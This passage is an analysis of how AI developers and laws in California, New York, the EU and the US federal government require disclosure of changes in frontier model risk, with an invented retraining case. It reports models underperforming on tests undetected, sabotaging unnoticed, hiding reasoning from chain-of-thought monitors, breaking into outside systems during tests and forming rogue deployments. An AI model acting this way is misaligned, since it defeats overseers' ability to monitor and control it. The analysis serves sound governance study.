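The rewriting continued after the release. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, meaning thorough evidence-based arguments about risk, an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers research,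 staff use, public release and the disclosure of incidents. These changes point towards assessing risk earlier, though not necessarily towards publishing the assessments earlier.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the model's safety, most of them comparisons with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. Astra is much better at cyberattacks and is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in that field.
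2. It is significantly harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful help, including in long conversations.
3. It is better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.
4. OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever outside users run Astra with tools, as it does inside the company.
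5. Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information there.
6. It resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents better, and takes fewer destructive actions in browsing and office tasks.
7. It responds more safely to difficult requests, including those where the danger emerges only from the wider conversation.

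The first and fifth points describe higher risk, while the rest describe better behaviour or stronger safeguards. Anthropic gives a single level of risk for each threat in its Risk Reports, but OpenAI does not combine these points into one in the overview. This leaves readers unsure how much the better alignment makes up for the weaker monitoring.

The two are hard to separate. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. It stressed that it had found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But alignment tests can be less informative when a model can hide its reasoning. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

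The finding is also relevant to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets three tiers for loss of control, a risk that the Preparedness Framework does not track as a separate category. A model at the second tier can "reliably evade detection" by several methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. The card's overview describes Astra as evading monitors only "sometimes" and does not assign it a tier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but a stated tier would have helped readers judge how close Astra was to the next one.

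OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores in the original cards. It also advises against comparing Astra's results directly with scores in previous cards, because the tests and grading have changed. The figures for both models in the Astra card are therefore a better basis for comparing Astra with Sol. On one set of tests for hidden malicious instructions, for example, the success rate of the model's defences rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

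### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and critical levels

Google DeepMind organises its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without further protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds below these levels. A model that passes an alert threshold on an early-warning test hasn't necessarily reached the critical level, but it might do so before the next round of tests, so the company investigates further.

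Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also added tracked capability levels in some fields on April 17, 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Unlike an alert, which is a warning from a test, a tracked level is a level of risk below critical. Reaching one triggers an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the danger. This partly solves the problem of coarse ratings, because a model that has become significantly riskier can now prompt action without being at a critical level.

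Google DeepMind also compares a new model with a described level of ability rather than with the previous model, although the September 2025 version of its framework also called for a new assessment when an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. In 2025, it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of unreleased models that reach its critical levels for AI research. It publishes the results mainly in model cards and, for some major models, in separate framework reports.

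For Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, Google's model card gave the main conclusion, that the model had reached no critical capability level, and the framework report explained the evidence for each kind of risk. In cybersecurity, the model passed an alert threshold but not the critical level, the same result as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's official position therefore didn't change, even though the newer model was more capable.

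For ordinary content safety, the card reported how much Gemini 3 Pro's results had changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro's, without giving the underlying scores. This shows the direction of change, but a reader cannot tell whether a small improvement followed good results or poor ones.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's framework of February 2025 centred on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons, given what people could already do without it. The baseline therefore moves as other developers release stronger models, unlike OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline. A new Meta model could be more dangerous than the last one and still add little risk by this measure if similar models were already available.

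xAI, which develops the Grok models, took a different approach in its August 2025 framework. It set limits on how a model behaves, including how often it answers restricted questions about weapons and how often it lies in a standard honesty test. Such limits could catch a model that had become more willing to cause harm without becoming more capable, which Anthropic's rule for released models would miss. They could also miss the reverse. A much more capable model that refused just as often would stay within the limits, though any dangerous answer it did give would be more useful to an attacker.

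Meta also made firmer promises than xAI about when it would test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' frameworks, lists Meta but not xAI among the nine companies whose policies address how often to evaluate models. If a policy has no testing schedule, outsiders have little basis for calling an assessment late.

Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with external testers. The index grades safety practices in general, so these rankings are only weak evidence of how well each company reports a change in risk.

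### Late and missing cards in 2025

Three releases in 2025 led to public arguments about missing safety documents. In each case, the company explained why it had not published anything yet, or had at least run some tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available, although anyone could already use it. Google published a short card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it left out the results of tests under Google's own safety framework. Google later reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so the card had omitted information about a real change in risk.

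OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. This fit its practice of publishing findings for frontier releases, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's judgment of which models counted as frontier. The company later argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than its o3 model. These are sensible reasons to shorten a system card, but they don't clearly justify omitting it.

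xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not released the results. It published a model card about six weeks after the launch.

The companies now have less room for such explanations. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a transparency report with a new frontier model, whatever they call the document. OpenAI also publishes addenda for smaller releases such as GPT-6.1 Terra, so a model that does not advance the frontier can still get a public assessment. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it published a card immediately and promised an updated one for general release, which it published in July. In 2025, Google had used the same distinction between early and general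 release to justify waiting to publish.

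## What laws and government agreements require

Most of the reporting rules described so far are promises that companies wrote for themselves and can revise. California and the European Union now have laws on the subject, New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. Of these, only the EU's arrangements require a developer to explain what has changed about a model's risk, and the explanation goes to a regulator rather than to the public.

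### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a frontier model, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so further training can bring an existing model above the threshold. Most of the duties about catastrophic risk apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

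The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

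The definition excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a risk on the grounds that rival chatbots give the same answer. This rule is stricter than the marginal-risk argument in Anthropic's policy.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, nor does use by the developer's own staff. But a release to a few selected partners is a deployment if they use the model for their own work. Anthropic's policy does not make clear whether such a release counts as deployment for models such as Claude Mythos 5.

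The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. It could consider the amount of extra training, test scores or changes to safeguards, and its choice affects what the public learns. If a developer considered only the amount of training, a short round of fine-tuning that made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests might not require a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they can interpret the phrase without disclosing how.

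A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer has to include its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise:

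- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their frameworks
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

The law does not require developers to compare a new report or model with an earlier one. A developer could report that its new model had reached a dangerous level of ability without mentioning that the previous model had not. However, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

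SB 53 covers some cases that Anthropic's off-cycle rule misses. It applies to every new frontier model, even one that is barely better than the last. A developer that released several models with small gains would therefore publish a summary for each, though readers would have to compare the summaries themselves.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Unlike Anthropic's own 30-day rule for internal models, the law doesn't bring the deadline forward for a new model, so the office might not hear about a dangerous model until almost three months after the developer's staff started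 using it.

The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, which protects honest assessments that turn out to be wrong. The exemption probably covers many outdated assessments too, since the company may have had good reason to believe them when it published them, and the law does not explicitly require companies to correct them. A company would find it much harder to defend repeating an old conclusion after its own tests had contradicted it.

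Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with revenue in the billions. But a large developer can face the penalty for failing to follow its own framework, so a promise in the framework to explain changes in risk would be legally enforceable. Companies can limit this by making some promises only in a separate voluntary document, where they may not be enforceable in this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, is separate from the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

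### The EU's Model Reports

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. The Act, however, binds companies whether or not they sign the Code.

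A company that signs the Code agrees to write a Safety and Security Model Report on each model and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must justify in detail the company's view that the model's risks are acceptable. The company must always consider the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each test.

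Several parts of the report are about change. The company must describe how the model differs from others it has on the market, and how the model's versions differ in their risks and safeguards. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and OpenAI promises to keep a similar list. The company must also tell the AI Office about developments that matter beyond this model, such as models' written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

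A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds up in some material way. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed has come about.
- The model's abilities, its tendencies or what it has access to have changed materially, or will do so, for instance because of further training or new tools.
- People are using the model in a materially different way, or building it into different systems.
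- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New research or better testing methods suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Of these, only a gain in ability could trigger an update under Anthropic's rule for released models.

| Event | What the company must do, and when |
|---|---|
| It puts a new model on the EU market | Give the AI Office the Model Report by that time |
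| It deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | Complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market |
| It learns of other grounds for an update | Complete the update within a reasonable time |
| The model remains among its most capable on the market | Provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| It approves an update | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

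If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late. But it must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for accepting the risk and any developments that are relevant beyond that one model.

Every update must include a changelog that describes how and why the company changed the report. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring an explicit account of changed risk. The Code does not specify how detailed the changelog must be, but the AI Office also gets the updated report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public may see much less, because a company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

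The Code also reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one, which it calls a safe reference model. The earlier model must have completed the full risk assessment, with its report in the AI Office's hands, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

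1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk materially.

The company compares the new model with an earlier model that counts as safe. It does this separately for each risk and must justify the comparison in the Model Report. Where the new model qualifies, the company doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update and the public summary. If the earlier model later stops counting as safe, the company has six months to find another one for comparison or do the work it skipped.

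Because the comparison includes tendencies and safeguards, a model that was equally capable but much more deceptive should not qualify. Small increases are harder to catch because the Code does not explicitly prevent a company from comparing each model with the one before it, so they could add up, as they can under Anthropic's rule. But a model that skipped part of the assessment has arguably not completed the full process, and if so, the company could not use it as a safe reference model. The allowance for models from before July 2025 matters less because the strongest current models are far more capable than those.

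### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first major dispute concerns the tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. Bloomberg reported that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

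The Commission sent each company two rounds of questions, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, an article on a Taiwanese news site (黃, 2026). In the second round, it asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The companies had answered both rounds by late November, but the Commission refused to disclose the number of incidents. It has not found either company in breach of the Act.

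The Act exempts research, testing and development. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already questioning in October whether the Act applied to these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that it very clearly does not apply to testing and development. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing. But the official argued that the Act could apply once a model had escaped from a test and affected the EU market, and noted that Hugging Face has EU customers.

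Bloomberg's sources described a broader argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would bring much more of a company's internal work under the Act, because a company can assess a model badly even if the model never escapes. The Code partly supports the argument, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. However, a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a law. If Scannell is right, the Commission may have little power to demand an account of changed risk until a company is ready to put the model on the market.

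### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk and have matching requirements for transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The comparison mentions no duty to explain how a model's risk differs from that of an earlier model.

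| Rule | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a fee |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

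A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, some of its owners and its contacts, so it would not reveal a change in a model's abilities. The shorter deadline for reporting incidents would rarely apply to such a change. In California, an increase in a model's dangerous abilities would not by itself count as a critical safety incident, which generally involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases the risk.

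New York's new office might be able to use its rulemaking power to require developers to compare each new model with the previous one, without new legislation. The office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its authority as broad. Cooley found no similar rulemaking power in California's law.

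New York's amended act also dropped some stronger requirements. The original act would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would also have banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act no longer covers a model just because a developer distilled it from a frontier model, so a small distilled model could keep much of the larger model's knowledge of biology and still fall below the computing threshold in both states.

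Both state laws could also be short-lived. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state laws on AI, although the law firm Cooley advised companies to keep complying until Congress or the courts acted.

### The White House Accord

Six months after New York dropped its audit requirement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised the federal government that they would hire auditors by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump published the accord on September 29, 2026, and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

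The accord did not say when the companies had to do any of this. They agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in December, and the White House published them on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
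| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and none is tied to the release of a new or changed model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding.

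Even a voluntary audit could be useful if the auditor looks at the right decisions. For example, an auditor could check whether a company had applied its own definition of a substantial modification consistently. An outsider would struggle to check this.

### A retrained model that keeps its name

An invented case shows how these rules would work together. A large developer sells a model called Heron in California, New York and the EU, and has signed both the EU Code and the White House Accord. In January 2027 it retrains Heron to make it better at laboratory work. Quick tests on February 1 suggest that the new version gives people with basic scientific training much more help with a known biological weapon than the old one did. The company plans to release the new version on March 1, with the same safeguards and name.

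| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline | What they must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public | March 1, if the retraining counts as a substantial modification | Summaries of the risk assessment and its results |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The next regular summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| RAISE Act | The public and New York's regulator | As in California, unless the regulator has added rules or agreed to another schedule | As in California, unless the regulator has added rules |
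| EU Code | The AI Office | Within five business days of the company approving the update, which must be complete before March 1 | The full updated report and a changelog |
| White House Accord | Nobody | None | Nothing specific to Heron |

In California, whether the company must publish a report depends on its framework. Suppose the framework treats a modification as substantial only if the model crosses a new capability threshold. If the new Heron crosses one, the company must publish a transparency report by March 1. It doesn't have to publish anything if Heron has improved a great deal but is still below the next threshold. In that case the company could stay silent about the biological risk, but it couldn't safely tell customers that the risk was unchanged, because it would know that this was misleading.

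The confidential summary might not help much. If the company sent its last one on January 15, the next would be due around April 15, six weeks after the release. It also covers only risk from internal use, but the main danger here is that a customer will misuse the model. New York's regulator would probably receive much the same information.

The AI Office would learn more. Under the Code, a model can have many versions, so the new Heron is not exempt just because it keeps the name. Because the company is deliberately changing the model's abilities, it must complete a full assessment before March 1, though it can reuse any parts of the old one that are still appropriate. It might also be able to treat the new version as similarly safe with respect to manipulation, but not biological weapons. To assess the biological weapons risk, it needs outside evaluators unless it has looked for qualified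 ones and found none.

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company that began on February 1 would finish on Friday, February 26. If it approved the updated report that day, it would have to give the AI Office access by March 5, four days after customers could start using the model. If the assessment found the risk unacceptable, the company would have to reduce it before releasing the model. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the dated commitments under the Accord do not require this.

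EU and US requirements differ more if the company misses the problem. Suppose it releases the new Heron without noticing the improvement in biology, and an outside researcher discovers it in May. Under the Code, the company would have to update its report within a reasonable time, because the finding would undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. California requires a new transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the researcher's discovery would not trigger one. New York's matching requirement would work the same way.

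## Models used inside a company before public release

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on April 7, 2026. The company normally uses its models internally before announcing them, and it never releases some of them to the public. Internal use can still change the level of catastrophic risk, sometimes in ways that ordinary customers' use would not.

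### Why internal use changes the risk

AI companies use their models internally to work on other models. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers misalignment risk from Mythos Preview, staff use the model for research, model training, security and safeguards. It often acts as an autonomous agent and can do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Although it has no permission to manage access controls, Anthropic found that it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in the assessment, so limits on its access could not rule out any of those actions.

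Anthropic considered six ways in which the model might cause serious harm. Four involve the company's research or its later models:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research
- undermining a particular safety project
- hiding weaknesses in code that a future misaligned model could use
- poisoning the training data of future models

In the other two, the model copies itself out of the company or keeps running inside it without permission. Damage to research or training data can outlast the model that caused it. Staff might use a model for two months and then retire it without ever releasing it, but a flaw it left in the training data could still end up in a successor with millions of users.

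Internal models can also run with weaker safeguards. The February Risk Report includes an alignment assessment of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses less often. It also describes how Anthropic monitored Claude Code, its coding tool. Most users let the tool change code without approving each edit. For more than 90% of employees, another Claude model checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands, and flagged about 10,000 items a week. After automated filtering, one researcher read summaries of the remaining items and about 20 full transcripts.

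Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, that its monitoring had since expanded to cover most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that they still could.

The harm can reach outsiders before a release, as it did when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Other incidents are minor. OpenAI tested new monitoring by replaying internal tasks in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. In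 one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other live machines. It tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but expected this to become substantially easier within months. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

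### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish an analysis if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of that determination.

The policy sets no deadline for making the determination. Anthropic might need months of use to see that a model is riskier than it looked, and the 30 days would start only then. In a follow-up letter about Claude's attacks on outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and that Anthropic missed it for roughly three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The 30-day deadline would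 not have helped in April, because it depends on what the company has determined.

The next Risk Report is the fallback, but it can be months away. Suppose staff started using a new model on July 16, 2026, the day after the coverage date of the August Risk Report. Anthropic published that report on August 14 and can wait up to six months to publish the next one. If it never released the new model, the deadlines would be as follows.

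| What Anthropic does | When a public analysis is due |
|---|---|
| Determines on July 20 that the model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed | August 19, 2026 |
| Makes the same determination on November 2 | December 2, 2026 |
| Makes no such determination, but uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research | In the next Risk Report, by February 14, 2027 |
| Makes no such determination and uses the model only for other work | Never |

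In the third case, the public could wait 213 days. The wait might be longer if Anthropic stopped using the model before the next coverage date, because a Risk Report only has to cover the internal models in use on that date. Anthropic also promises to review decisions made between reports to deploy models internally, but only for models within a report's scope, and it is unclear whether that would include a retired model.

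The rule was broader in version 3.0, when Anthropic applied it to all the capability thresholds in the policy, including those for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 also tied the 30-day deadline to the scope of Risk Reports, which automatically included any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Version 3.4 still requires the next Risk Report to cover such a model. But the 30-day rule now has its own test, which does not mention autonomous research, so this use no longer clearly triggers the deadline.

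There is a reasonable case for leaving weapons out of reports on models used only inside a company. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it argued that the main danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a few employees who might steal a model added little to that danger. By the same reasoning, a model that only staff can use poses little weapons risk.

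However, contractors as well as staff use models outside a company's public products. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. Anthropic disclosed this in the August Risk Report, about four months after the gap ended. Even the old rule might not have forced an earlier disclosure, since the problem was a missing safeguard rather than a newly dangerous model. But the gap weakens the assumption that a model is safe from misuse until its release. Outsiders could also steal an internal model's weights and run it without the company's filters.

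### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that, for the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got access to an early version on February 24, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

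In its Risk Report from the same month, Anthropic wrote that none of its internal models had capabilities beyond those of Opus 4.6. That statement was probably out of date by the end of February.

On April 7, Anthropic gave a small number of partners access to the model for defensive cybersecurity work. It withheld general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. It published the system card and the separate update on misalignment the same day, 42 days after internal use began.

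Those dates do not show whether Anthropic met the 30-day deadline, which depends on when it determined that the model posed significantly greater risk. If it did so on February 24, the analysis was due on March 26. If it did so on March 8 or later, it published in time. In the card, Anthropic justified the analysis by quoting its rule for released models, although a footnote describes Mythos Preview as not released.

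The card did explain how the model affected each part of the February assessment:

| Threat | February 2026 rating | Assessment of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | The model is more capable, works more autonomously and is better at getting around restrictions |
| Automated research | Very low | Below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model | Progress was faster than the previous trend, for reasons other than AI's help with research |
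| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Unchanged | The model is more capable, but its overall profile is similar and its filters are better |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Unchanged, even if Anthropic released the model generally | The model is still weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement |

Anthropic's risk ratings changed little with Mythos Preview, but some of the evidence behind them became weaker. The model scored at or near the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on noisy trends and staff members' impressions. Anthropic also gave less weight to the model's resemblance to its predecessors as evidence of safety, because the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases.

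Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks with this model, but warned that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable ones. It found some of these problems only after staff had started using the model. An analysis published in the first week would have missed them, which is a reason to give the company some time before it publishes. But staff also used the model for part of those six weeks under safeguards with undetected faults.

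### Model 2

The August Risk Report covered Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. The company told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates in its normal research. Staff nevertheless used it "heavily", as they did Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks.

How much riskier Model 2 is depends on the measure. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic describing it as slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall but worse in some areas. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) cites two results from the August report. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index, a lead thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%,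 compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second result matters more for automated research, and a gain of eight points over the best earlier score could reasonably count as significant.

Anthropic staff were using Model 2 by July 15, at least 30 days before the public learned about it on August 14. If Anthropic had determined on July 15 that the model posed significantly greater risk, it would have published the Risk Report on the last permitted day. But it may never have made that determination, since it can include models in a Risk Report that it isn't required to cover. It seems to have done so with Model 1, another internal model, which thezvi describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and not intended for wide use even by staff.

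The public learned about Model 2 partly because of when the report was due. If staff had first used the model on July 16, Anthropic could have left it out of the August report and might not have covered it in a report until February 2027.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This is firmer than OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework from May, which says that risk assessment "may" take place during development.

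A review before staff use has two advantages over Anthropic's 30-day rule. It can stop a dangerous model before anyone relies on it, and it does not require the company to conclude first that the model is riskier than its predecessors. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was similar, but the 30-day rule does not require such a review.

OpenAI's reviews also have a gap, because some models cause harm while still in research. The model that broke into Hugging Face was undergoing a test, so a review before staff use could have come too late. OpenAI partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards during the development of Critical models, but a less capable model, or one whose abilities the company had underestimated, could still be developed without them.

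The reviews are also internal, and passing one does not set a deadline for OpenAI to publish its findings. Anthropic's rule at least leads to a public document once the company has made its determination. A stronger rule would combine the two by requiring publication within a set time after a model enters wide staff use.

### How soon to tell the public

Companies have good reasons not to announce every internal model. Anthropic trains many exploratory versions, and a separate analysis of each would take staff time and give readers little useful information. Models also change during training, so a rushed analysis could describe a version that has since been replaced. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its slowest biology studies on an earlier version and then had to check that the final one had comparable abilities.

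Commercial and security concerns are harder to judge from outside. Competitors learn from an early announcement how far ahead a company is and when to expect a product. The announcement could also attract thieves, or alert attackers to a new ability before defenders are ready. With Mythos Preview, there was an obvious benefit in giving the model to people who maintain important software before publicizing what it could do.

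But these are mostly reasons to leave details out of an analysis, and Anthropic's policy already lets it redact information to protect intellectual property or public safety. In the August report, the company used a code name, compared Model 2 with named models and published some test scores without announcing a product. This was probably easier because the company had no upcoming launch to keep secret.

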